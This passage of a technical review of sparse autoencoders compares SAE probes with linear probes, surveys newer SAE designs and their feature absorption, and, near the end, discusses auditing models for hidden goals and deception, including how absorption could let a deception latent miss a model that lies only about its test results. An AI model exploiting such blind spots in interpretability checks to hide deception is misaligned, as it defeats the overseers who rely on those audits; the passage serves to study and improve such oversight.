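Anthropic had reported more favourable results in 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to tell harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. They used an 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and added extra biology text to the SAEs' training data. The classifiers could use every latent, but a penalty pushed most weights to zero. The input for each latent was its highest activation anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling).

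The SAE classifiers did as well as or slightly better than those using the original activations on prompts written by a language model. The largest gap was on a version of those prompts in other languages and encodings, including Korean, Hebrew and base64 (which encodes data as text), where the SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the classifier using the original activations. The classifiers using the original activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. Bricken and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and call the original activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when performance matters most.

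Kantamneni and colleagues offer two reasons why they didn't see the same advantage. First, Anthropic tested a single concept, which may be one of the few where SAE probes do better. They couldn't check this because they didn't have the data Anthropic used. Second, Anthropic's baseline may have been too weak. It applied max-pooling to each dimension of the activations, but in superposition those dimensions have no meaning of their own, and their highest values may come from unrelated tokens. Max-pooling suits latents better because a latent is supposed to represent the same thing on every token.

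A better baseline learns which tokens matter. Kantamneni and colleagues trained an attention-pooled probe, with one direction q for choosing tokens and another, v, for reading the concept:

$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{x_u \cdot q}}$$

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The weights α add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the readings at each token. On a random sample of datasets, they counted how often SAE probes won:

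| SAE probe | Baselines | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

The paper gives the sample size as 60, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Whichever total is right, the rise and fall in wins involve only a few datasets. The change still shows how easily a comparison can favour SAEs when only the SAE probe can use the whole text.

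Pooling doesn't explain all of the disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, cautions against reducing such conflicts to pooling, because the studies also use different latents, classifiers and baselines. Anthropic's extra biology text, for example, improved the classifiers on every dataset except the human-written one. It may also have helped the SAE classifier on translated prompts, where Gemma's English-trained latents failed.

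Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect biology misuse from the SAE's reconstruction error alone, and it did about as well as the one trained on the latents. They did not investigate why, but suggest that shrinkage could leave a small remnant of every latent's direction in the error. A good score on the error therefore does not by itself show that the dictionary is missing a concept.

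### When researchers choose a latent by its description

All these comparisons used labelled data to choose the latents. Someone exploring a dictionary would more often search the latents' descriptions. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this search works for 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B.

They took the concepts from the automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept came with a latent that was supposed to represent it. For each one, a language model wrote passages that express the concept. The evaluation set also had difficult negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. The supervised methods learned from 144 examples per concept. The average AUROC over the four layers was:

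| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| Best SAE latent, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 |

Difference in means uses the direction from the average activation of the negative examples to that of the positive ones.

The last row is striking because the researchers built each test from a latent's own description, which should favour SAEs. The latent often could not detect the concept described, but another latent in the same dictionary usually did much better. Most of the gap between 0.695 and 0.940 therefore comes from the descriptions, and only about a tenth comes from the limits of the best single latent. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor scores partly to automatic descriptions, which tend to focus on individual tokens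 and miss more abstract concepts.

For Gemma 2 2B, SAEs trained on the base model had to be applied to the chat version. This mismatch is unlikely to be the main problem, since the scores for the 9B model were even lower. The ranking also changed little when 3,600 added negative examples reduced the share of positives to about 1%.

The score for word counts makes the 0.917 less impressive. A classifier that knows only which words a passage contains did almost as well as the best latent, so many of these concepts must be easy to spot from vocabulary. The benchmark says little about concepts like harmful intent, where a prompt can contain violent words without being harmful. (*AxBench* is better known for finding that SAEs are poor at steering a model's output. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes that finding, but the dispute does not concern detection.)

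### Board games, where every property is known

Researchers can't be sure which concepts a model trained on ordinary text represents. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) reduced that doubt by using small language models trained only on records of chess or Othello games. The chess model was trained on the move lists of 16 million human games, without being given the rules, and makes a legal move 99.8% of the time. A linear probe can read the board state from its activations, so researchers can list the known concepts square by square, such as "there is a knight on f3".

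The study scored the dictionaries in two ways. Its coverage score finds the latent with the highest F1 for each board property and averages those F1 scores. Its reconstruction score instead takes all the latents that are nearly always right about some property when they fire, uses them together to fill in the board, and compares the result with the true position. Wizwand's *Board state reconstruction on Chess*, an online table of published results, lists these scores for the chess model:

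| Detector | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Best SAE | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a summary of the work, reports a reconstruction score of 0.95 for Othello, also below the linear probes' score.

Feature splitting would produce this difference between the two SAE scores. If a latent never fires wrongly, an F1 of 0.48 means that it fires on only 32% of the cases where the property is present. The best latent for "knight on f3" might respond only in certain openings, for example, while other latents cover the remaining positions. Together, the latents recover most of the board, although few board properties have a single latent that covers them fully. The reconstruction method ignores every latent that is not highly precise, so the shortfall in reconstruction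 does not prove that the SAE lost information.

The model's own features may also differ from the ones on the researchers' list. Representing that a move is legal, or that a piece is under attack, may be more useful for predicting the next move than representing that a particular square holds a knight. A linear probe could still read the knight's position from a combination of such features. In the Othello model, the ordinary units of one layer scored quite well on coverage without any SAE, so at least some board properties seem to be features there. For the chess model, a low coverage score could mean that the SAE split a feature or that the model never had a feature for that property.

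### What a partly random SAE can score

The SAEs trained on random-weight chess models did very badly, so the board-game scores depend on something the language model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, whose synthetic test had shown that good reconstruction does not guarantee recovery, asked a different question of real models. It kept the trained language model and made part of the SAE random. There were three versions:

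- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder columns keep their random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the columns can move, but only while their cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens per SAE. The researchers then ran SAEBench's sparse probing test with one latent per concept.

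In the main comparison, the random baselines had an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained SAEs and 0.50 for guessing. The baselines achieved 86% of the trained SAEs' improvement over guessing. The automatic interpretability scores were also close, at 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for the trained SAEs.

The frozen encoder is the stricter control for probing, because a probe uses the latents' activations, which come from the encoder. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so their latents can learn to detect a concept even if they add a random direction to the reconstruction. With batch TopK SAEs at an L0 of 225, the frozen-encoder version had an accuracy of 0.65, while the trained SAE and the frozen-decoder version both had 0.70. Learning the encoder directions therefore helps, but random ones still provide three-quarters of the improvement over guessing.

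The researchers attribute the high baseline scores to chance matches among the many latents. The broad concepts in SAEBench make such matches more likely, because texts in different languages or on different topics differ in many ways. In an extreme example from Kantamneni and colleagues' collection, one latent had an AUROC of about 0.99 for each of three news topics and 1.00 for whether a text was short. They concluded that the latent was responding to length, which happened to differ between the classes.

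The benchmark's scores are therefore weak evidence of whether an SAE has recovered a concept. Even when they are precise enough to rank two SAEs, the higher score may reflect something other than recovery. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents its results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of SAEs, and recommends that new designs show a clear lead over the random baselines.

Narrower concepts would probably be a better test. A random direction might separate sports news from business news fairly well, but is much less likely to match the 0.99 that latent 122774 reached in English on sentences that contain "living room".

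## How far changed training methods recover the missing concepts

Researchers have tried to fix these failures by changing how they train SAEs. The Matryoshka SAE, the change with the most evidence behind it, nearly eliminated absorption of first letters in one set of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Its benefits elsewhere are smaller and less consistent, and newer designs have trade-offs too.

### Matryoshka SAEs

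An ordinary SAE reconstructs each activation once, using its whole dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require several reconstructions: one from a small group at the start of the list, one from a larger group that contains it, and so on up to the full width. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. If dᵢ is the decoder column of latent i, the reconstruction from the first m latents and the loss are

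$$\hat{x}_m = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

$$L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \alpha L_{aux}$$

Here 𝓜 is the list of sizes, and the last term is a standard one that keeps latents from going dead. For Gemma 2 2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents are used in all five reconstructions and the last 34,816 in only one, so the early latents have to be useful on almost any text.

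This changes the incentive in the "short" example. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and the latent for "short" comes later. If the S latent does not fire on "short", the full dictionary can still reconstruct the activation exactly, but the smallest one has no other latent to supply the S direction.

The earlier proof that absorption lowers the loss can be extended to this case. Take two nested dictionaries, one with only the parent's latent and one with both latents, each paying an L1 penalty with coefficient λ. When the child's latent takes over a share δ of the parent, the squared error of the small dictionary rises by δ² on every shared input, and the two penalties together fall by 2λδ. The change in expected loss is

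$$\Delta L = p_{11}\,(\delta^2 - 2\lambda\delta)$$

This is lowest at δ = λ, so with a penalty coefficient λ of 0.02, the child's latent absorbs 2% of the parent instead of all of it.

The protection is lost if a parent and its child are in the same group of latents, because every reconstruction then includes both or neither, and the old incentive returns. The inner dictionaries are also narrow, which causes hedging, so a general latent may keep its full coverage but pick up a little of its most common children.

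In a toy model with 20 features arranged in a tree, an ordinary SAE's parent latents stopped firing whenever a child was active, while the Matryoshka SAE's parent latents kept firing. Bussmann and colleagues saw the same difference in a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on Lily or Sue, because each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for each name and a general latent that still fired on both.

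### Gains and costs on Gemma 2 2B

The Gemma SAEs had 65,536 latents and trained on 500 million tokens. At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues report:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Matryoshka autoencoders took about 50% longer to train. They also reconstructed slightly less accurately, which is expected because absorption is partly a way of reconstructing more with fewer latents. At higher L0, the language model predicted text about as well from their reconstructions as from those of other designs.

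SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) compared Matryoshka SAEs with six other designs and found them best on five of eight measures, mostly at an L0 between 40 and 200. Above 200, they often had no advantage. They did especially well on absorption and on a test that removes an unwanted concept, such as gender, from a classifier by switching off a few latents. Their advantage on the removal test did not appear on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model.

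Matryoshka SAEs also scored well when a single latent had to detect a concept, but all the SAEs scored within a narrow range. The best single-latent results came from wide ReLU SAEs, the oldest design, at an L0 above 200, though those SAEs did badly on most other measures.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether newer sparse autoencoder designs did better on their 113 datasets. They trained probes on 16 latents from each of eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, the last of which was Matryoshka. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant, and the variation in scores was much larger than the improvement.

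These results are compatible with a large fall in absorption. A probe that can use 16 latents can fill the gaps in a general latent by adding some of the specific latents that absorbed it, so it gains little when the gaps disappear. Kantamneni and colleagues also used dictionaries with about 16,000 latents, whereas SAEBench found clearer differences between designs at 65,000. Still, someone who wants to detect a concept and doesn't need a single latent for it has little reason to expect the new design to help much.

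### Recovery on synthetic data

Two synthetic tests give opposite impressions of Matryoshka SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they recovered only 7–9% of the features when feature frequencies had a long tail. With nesting, they recovered slightly more features of medium frequency but lost some of the most common ones. The features in this test were independent, so there were no parent features for nesting to protect from being absorbed by their children. Nesting also doesn't increase how much the loss falls when an SAE recovers a rare feature.

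On the *SynthSAEBench* data, which contain hierarchies, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. These SAEs still matched them best when the researchers varied the strength of correlations and the depth of the hierarchies. They did worse at low L0, apparently because many latents had died, and a modified training term only partly fixed this.

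The SAEs fall short of the probes' 0.974 even though every feature in this dataset is a single direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue from this that SAE training must be partly at fault when SAEs fail on language models. Researchers sometimes attribute those failures to the models not representing concepts as single directions.

Their results also show why better reconstruction is poor evidence that a changed method recovers missing concepts. A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses its latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. It reconstructed the activations better than any other design but recovered features poorly. As the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, it explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. It seems to exploit accidental overlaps between directions.

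### Tree SAEs

Nesting makes general latents more likely but doesn't record which specific latents belong to which general one. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds these links into the dictionary. Each latent below the top level has one parent, and it can fire only if the parent does:

$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if } f_{p(i)}^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here p(i) is the parent of latent i. The loss is the nested loss from Matryoshka SAEs, with one reconstruction for each level of the tree. During training, an algorithm periodically moves dead latents to parents that fire often or reconstruct badly.

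If the "short" latent is a child of the "starts with S" latent, the gate lets it fire only when the "starts with S" latent is also active. But the parent may be only weakly active, so partial absorption remains possible. Each latent also has only one parent. The word "short" both starts with S and describes size, so the gate can keep only one of those concepts from being fully absorbed.

Strict gating also fits poorly with some of the absorption that researchers have found in Gemma. The latent for "st" absorbed many S words but also fired on "RestController". If it were a child of "starts with S", it would no longer be able to fire on such cases.

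The main tests used SAEs trained on GPT-2, with about 24,000 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80. Tree SAEs matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and both did better than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs did better than Matryoshka SAEs in small dictionaries of about 6,000 latents and about the same in those of 49,000. They also reconstructed activations more accurately than either of the other two, so reducing absorption doesn't always worsen reconstruction. Their main drawback was a large number of dead latents, which the paper attributes to their rigid structure.

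To test the links between parent and child latents, the researchers trained a probe to detect when a child fires, then checked whether both latents' decoder columns were among the five closest to the probe's direction. Many more pairs passed this test in Tree SAEs than in other designs, but some still failed. Firing together is not enough to establish a real link. For example, a latent for times of day and weekdays had a supposed child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", where the parent was only faintly active.

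### Subspaces instead of single directions

Dalili and Mahdavi start from a different diagnosis, that some features seem to need more than one dimension. In Mistral-7B, for example, the activations for the months form a ring in calendar order. A latent has only one direction, so an SAE that can use only one latent at a time for the month needs many latents spaced around the ring. It needs at least 32 to keep the error below 5% of the ring's radius, and at least 158 to keep it below 1%.

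In general, if a feature has d dimensions and strength t, and the SAE may use k latents for it at once, with k < d, the number of latents N needed for an error of at most ε grows at least as fast as

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where C doesn't depend on ε. Allowing d active latents removes this requirement, but an L1 penalty still favours extra directions, for the same reason that it favours a single latent for blue squares.

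Their subspace-aware SAE replaces single latents with groups. Each group has several encoder rows and decoder columns that switch on together, and the SAE keeps the s groups with the largest total response:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in T_s(x)} D_g E_g\, x$$

E and D are a group's encoder and decoder blocks, and T is the set of active groups. Each active group counts the same toward sparsity however many of its dimensions it uses, so splitting a ring into separate latents no longer makes the code sparser. A further penalty discourages unnecessary dimensions within a group.

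One test used synthetic data with features of up to 16 dimensions. When the number of latents a TopK SAE could use per input was halved from 64 to 32, the number that shared a 16-dimensional feature rose from about 32 to 647. The subspace-aware SAE needed one or two groups of latents for such a feature. But the researchers built the data to match their own assumption, so the result is weak evidence of how common these features are in language models.

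### Absorption in families of concepts

The same paper extends the absorption test from spelling to ten families of words: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. For each family, Dalili and Mahdavi collected occurrences of 4 to 16 members in ordinary text and trained a linear probe on GPT-2's activations to tell them from other tokens. They used sparse probes to find the family's main latents, then measured how much of the signal along the linear probe's direction came from other latents. A latent for "Monday" would count as absorbing if it supplied the weekday direction while the general weekday latent was inactive.

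With 24,576 decoder columns and an L0 of 120, the scores were:

| Design | First letters, average | Families, average | Families, main latents silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7% | 52.7% | 25.0% |
| BatchTopK | 25.3% | 55.2% | 29.6% |
| Matryoshka | 37.5% | 46.4% | 25.2% |
| Subspace-aware | 11.3% | 23.9% | 10.9% |

The last column gives the share of tokens on which no main latent was active and another unit supplied a substantial part of the signal. For ordinary SAEs, this happened on at least a quarter of the tokens that the probe classified correctly. TopK's average score had a standard deviation of 18 points across training runs, so Matryoshka's small lead over it may be chance.

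The comparison also favours groups because, for families, the researchers scored each group of six columns as a whole, and six columns can cover a family more easily than one. When they cut the group width to two, the family score rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to Matryoshka's. On first letters they scored each column separately, and the subspace-aware SAE still did best, so the scoring method can't explain the whole advantage.

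In another test, a classifier had to identify which member of a family was present, such as which weekday. With at most six columns, it got 86.2% right using a subspace group and 68.9% using latents from the best ordinary SAE. With up to 24 columns, the figures were 94.8% and 86.7%. The ordinary SAEs had much of the missing information, but it was spread over more latents.

Reconstruction suffers more than with nesting. On a scale where the original activations score 100% and replacing them with zeros scores 0%, GPT-2's predictions scored 98.7% with the subspace-aware SAE and 99.6% to 99.7% with the others, so its shortfall from 100% was three to four times as large. The groups were also harder for language models to describe. One group responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six-dimensional space. Someone looking for months would find the group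 easily but would then have to work out which region represents them.

### Disagreement about Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2

In the table above, Matryoshka SAEs had the worst score on first letters, although on Gemma they had cut absorption to a tenth of the BatchTopK level. At an L0 of 240 they did even worse, at 52.1%, compared with 23.1% for TopK.

The choice of language model can't be the whole explanation, because *Tree SAE* also used GPT-2 and found less absorption in Matryoshka SAEs than in TopK ones. That study used a different layer and a lower L0, and the sizes of the nested dictionaries may matter too. Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time, so the 0.05 figure is good evidence that nesting can nearly eliminate first-letter absorption, but not that it usually does.

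### Repairs that conflict

A training change that improves recovery of one kind of concept can worsen recovery of another. In a subspace-aware SAE with 12,288 columns and an L0 of 30, no single group width was best for both first letters and families. Narrowing the groups from six columns to two cut absorption of first letters from 14.9% to 7.7% but raised absorption of families from 7.9% to 19.3%. Narrower groups let more groups be active at once, which seems to help with letters, but they leave each group less room for a family with internal structure.

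Another change lets latents be negative. Ordinary latents can't be, so a concept with two opposite ends, such as male and female, needs two latents. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) keep the activations with the largest absolute values. One of their latents fires positively on "man" and negatively on "woman". They report better reconstruction than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs across four language models, and better results overall on seven probing and steering tasks.

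This could also repair the failure Bal found, where a toy model stored two features in opposite directions and the SAE's only latent for them fired for just one. But the two features were unrelated in meaning, so a latent that covered both would mix concepts in a new way, representing one when positive and the other when negative.

Two other proposals keep single latents and add a training term. *C²R* (2026) encourages an SAE to choose latents consistently across inputs, and *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts patterns of word co-occurrence in the training text. Both report less absorption, and *C²R* reports no loss of reconstruction quality.

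### Wider dictionaries and more data

A wider dictionary can capture rarer concepts, as it did in Claude 3 Sonnet, but it also creates more opportunities for absorption. In SAEBench, going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. These were also the only SAEs that generally got better at isolating an unwanted concept as they got wider. Nesting is therefore useful even where it doesn't raise probing scores, because it avoids much of the harm from widening a dictionary to cover more concepts.

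Width affects absorption less consistently on GPT-2. At an L0 of 120, average first-letter absorption in Dalili and Mahdavi's BatchTopK SAEs fell from 31.7% to 14.5% as the number of columns rose from 12,288 to 49,152. Over the same range, absorption of families rose from 52.2% to 65.1%.

More training data helps only a little after the early part of training, at least with common concepts. Karvonen and colleagues tested TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents at several points during training on 500 million tokens. On most measures, the SAEs made most of their gains in the first 50 million tokens and improved slowly after that. The researchers caution that wider dictionaries may need more data.

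No design discussed here has been shown to solve the problem of rare concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or levels of sparsity, so which concepts get a latent still depends on the random seed.

### Whether a repair would help with harmful intent

None of the papers on these designs reports a test on harmful intent. Their evidence comes mostly from first letters, word families and broad categories such as professions, languages and news topics, which can usually be identified from a single word or the general vocabulary. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a study in which SAE probes beat ordinary ones on safety-related datasets, but that study changed the probe instead of the SAE. Its SAE probes used every latent and combined tokens, while its ordinary probes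 were limited to one token.

Researchers could now repeat the March 2025 comparison with the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for chat models, which use a Matryoshka loss. The comparison needs only labelled prompts and a linear probe. If absorption caused the sparse probes to miss harmful requests on particular topics, Matryoshka SAEs should narrow the gap. They would be less likely to help with the loss of 0.048 in AUROC when the probe used the SAE's reconstruction. Matryoshka and subspace-aware SAEs both reconstruct activations slightly less accurately than the designs they are meant to replace, so they could discard more of the signal.

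## What missing known concepts imply about finding unknown ones

Researchers seldom need an SAE to detect a concept they can already name, because a linear probe usually detects it better. The missed concepts matter more when researchers hope to use SAEs to find concepts nobody thought to look for. A dictionary with some good latents may be enough to find something unexpected in a model, but researchers who want to conclude that the model contains nothing else of concern need a dictionary that misses almost nothing.

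### Finding something and ruling something out

A hypothetical example shows how much these aims differ. Suppose a model represents 50 concepts that would surprise its developers, and each has an 8% chance of getting a latent, independently of the others. (Most SAE designs recovered about 8% of the features in the synthetic test with long-tailed frequencies.) The dictionary would have latents for four of the 50 on average, and the chance that it has at least one would be 1 − 0.92⁵⁰, or about 98%.

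Now suppose an auditor is worried about one particular concept, such as a goal that the model hides from its users, and puts the probability that the model represents it at p. If the model does represent it, the probability that the dictionary has a latent for it is c. Assume that no such latent ever appears when the concept is absent. If the auditor searches the dictionary and finds nothing, Bayes' theorem gives

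$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{no latent}) = \frac{p\,(1-c)}{p\,(1-c) + (1-p)}$$

For a prior probability of 10%, the results are:

| Coverage c | Probability after a failed search |
|---|---|
| 8% | 9.3% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary had a latent for 60% of London boroughs. At that level of coverage, failing to find a concept in the dictionary gives some reassurance that the model lacks it. At 8% coverage, a failed search gives almost none, although a dictionary with that coverage was still nearly certain to contain at least one unexpected concept.

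Real dictionaries probably violate the assumption about absent concepts, because some latents match by chance. If a search found a plausible latent 30% of the time when the concept was absent, then at 60% coverage a failed search would lower the probability only to about 6%, and a successful one would raise it to only about 18%. After a successful search, though, the auditor has a latent to test, and can check whether it fires on new examples and affects the model's behaviour, while a failed search provides nothing to test.

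Auditors also tend to worry about more than one concept. If each of 20 independent concepts has a 10% prior probability of being in the model, the chance that the model has at least one is 88%. If the searches for all 20 fail, that chance falls to 58% at 60% coverage and to about 2% at 99% coverage.

### Enumerative safety

Enumerative safety, the most ambitious plan for SAEs, is the hope of listing all of a model's features and checking whether any are dangerous. It needs coverage close to 99%. Elhage and colleagues suggested it in their 2022 paper on superposition. Listing features requires separating them first. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described work on superposition as laying the foundation for the field's larger aims.

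The plan requires every dangerous feature to have a latent that fires when it should. The model almost certainly represents many worrying concepts. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power-seeking and dangerous content such as making bioweapons. They caution against reading much into this, because representing the concept of lying is different from lying. A safety check would therefore have to test when the deception latent fires.

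Suppose the deception latent fires on 60% of the occasions when the model deceives someone. If its misses were random, the chance that it would miss ten such occasions in a row would be about 1 in 10,000. But misses caused by absorption follow a pattern. The S latent in Gemma, for example, would fail to fire on "short" every time. If the model deceived people only about its test results, for instance, and a narrower latent for test results had absorbed deception, the general latent could miss every occasion, however many the auditor examined.

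Enumerative safety also assumes that there is a definite list of features to complete. The best argument for this is Peng and colleagues' theory of atomic features. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features, and that all combinations of K features occur in a rich enough variety of strengths. They prove that, under these conditions, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer features in total would sometimes need at least 2K of them at once.

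Their guarantee about what an SAE will find is much weaker, and it favours common features. With the features numbered from most to least common, and pᵢ for the share of inputs on which feature i is active, a well-trained dictionary of m latents is certain to recover feature i if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. The sum is the combined frequency of all the features that rank below the top m. If frequencies follow a power law, with pᵢ proportional to i to the power −α and α above 1, the number of features the guarantee covers grows as m to the power 1 − 1/α. Doubling that number takes a dictionary four times as wide when α is 2 and eight times as wide when α is 1.5. Under Zipf's law, where α is 1, the guarantee covers at most a few features until the dictionary is nearly as wide as the whole list. In the researchers' simulations SAEs recovered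 many more features than this, so the theorem understates what they can do. But it offers no assurance about rare features, which an auditor may most need to rule out.

Even a complete list of features might leave something out. A chess program could move its knights correctly without a feature for the rule if many smaller mechanisms together produced legal moves. A tendency to deceive could arise in the same way.

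Smith and colleagues write that it is unclear whether models contain a true set of concepts, and that several important goals may not require one. A decent approximation of a model's computation might be enough to debug a mysterious failure, or to tell whether the model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

### The case for using SAEs on unknown concepts

Three months after Google DeepMind cut back its SAE research, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that SAEs fail and succeed at different kinds of task. Simpler methods tend to outperform SAEs when researchers specify a concept at the start, whether to detect it, steer a model towards it or make a model forget it. SAEs have done well when the task is to find concepts that researchers haven't specified.

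One example is studying what makes people click on headlines. Researchers trained an SAE on headline embeddings, selected the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe what each one responds to. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

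The other main example comes from Anthropic, which used a method closely related to SAEs to study how a model writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" and another for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model had written any of the second line. This suggested that the model chooses its rhyme in advance, and experiments that altered the activations confirmed it.

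Peng and colleagues also explain why unreliable latents do less harm in this kind of work. Once researchers have a hypothesis about headlines, they can label the headlines for the concept and test the hypothesis without the SAE. If the latent fired on only some of the relevant headlines, labeling can still identify the others, whereas a classifier built on that latent would miss them.

This argument holds for hypotheses that reach the testing stage, but a concept without a latent never gets that far, and a latent with many gaps may not either. Suppose a rare concept predicts engagement, and its latent fires on a share r of its cases and never fires wrongly. If the gaps have nothing to do with engagement, the latent's correlation with engagement is about

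$$\rho_{\text{latent}} \approx \sqrt{r}\;\rho_{\text{concept}}$$

With a recall of 25%, the correlation is half what it should be, so researchers would need about four times as many headlines to detect it. A large dataset can make up for this loss.

Low precision would be a bigger problem for discovery than low recall. As Peng and colleagues point out, if the "rabbit" latent had fired on all animals, it would have been hard to tell whether the model was planning its rhyme. Absorption mainly lowers recall and leaves precision high, so it harms discovery less than it harms classifiers. Hedging should harm discovery more than absorption does, because it mixes concepts together.

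The paper defines an unknown concept broadly, as one the researcher couldn't have named in advance as the answer. Surprise, for example, is a familiar concept, but it would count as unknown to a researcher who didn't know that it predicts clicks. So the main results show that SAEs can help people pick relevant concepts out of thousands of candidates, but they are weaker evidence that SAEs reveal concepts no one has thought of.

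The researchers in the headline study could also use engagement as a filter, so they had to interpret only the latents that predicted it. An auditor with no particular behaviour to explain has no such filter. Spending ten seconds on each of the 12 million live latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary would take a person almost four years without a break. In practice a language model would have to read the latents' descriptions, which are often wrong.

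Peng and colleagues suggest that SAEs could be used in future to discover which features high-stakes decision tools rely on. Even a partial list would be valuable to a researcher who suspects bias in a hiring tool. But people could also start using such lists to rule features out, and a regulator who wanted to certify that the tool uses no illegitimate feature would need a complete list.

### Whether known concepts are a fair sample

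Applying the results for known concepts to unknown ones assumes that the two are alike, but there are reasons to expect lower coverage of unknown concepts. Researchers mostly test concepts that are common in text, while concepts no one has thought of may be rare. In Claude 3 Sonnet, rarer concepts were less likely to have a latent. Unknown concepts may also be more general than known ones, with more specific concepts under them whose latents could absorb them, or they may combine many simpler concepts, as harmful intent might.

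However, a concept can be unfamiliar to people and still be common inside a model. According to Google DeepMind, one unexpected discovery made with SAEs is that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. This representation could matter almost every time a name appears in a text, yet no standard list of concepts would have included it.

Unknown concepts are also harder to recognise. When researchers test for a known concept, they use labelled examples to find the best latent, and they can recombine a concept the SAE has split. Without labels, they have only the latents' descriptions. If an SAE divided an unfamiliar concept among eleven latents, an auditor would see eleven narrow descriptions and might never notice what they had in common. If specific latents had absorbed the concept completely, every description would be about something else. *AxBench* showed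 that even for known concepts, descriptions are a much worse guide to the right latent than labelled examples.

The probability c in the example should therefore include the chance that the auditor recognises the latent. If the dictionary has a latent for 60% of such concepts and the auditor would recognise half of those latents, c is 30%. A failed search then lowers a 10% prior only to about 7%.

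Sparse autoencoders could capture a larger share of unknown concepts than of known ones. People choose the known concepts, and some of them may not match anything the model represents as a unit. The letter latents in Gemma, for instance, seemed to detect that a letter was near the start of a word. A dictionary could therefore miss many human concepts while capturing most of the model's own, including those researchers didn't choose to test. But this mismatch can't explain the losses in synthetic data, where the known concepts are exactly the true features.

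Even a long list of concepts discovered with SAEs shows only that the method works sometimes. We can't use the list to estimate how many concepts the method missed, because it includes only those an SAE could find.

An auditor who can't decide between these arguments can average their coverage estimates. If coverage is equally likely to be 60% or 8%, the average is 34%, and a failed search again lowers the 10% prior to about 7%. Only the average matters for a single concept, so the higher estimate helps only in proportion to its probability.

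### Estimating what every dictionary misses

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see what share of a second catch has marks. If 40% of the second catch does, the first catch probably contained about 40% of all the fish. Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed could serve as two catches. With n₁ and n₂ latents, of which m match, the estimated number of features in the model is

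$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

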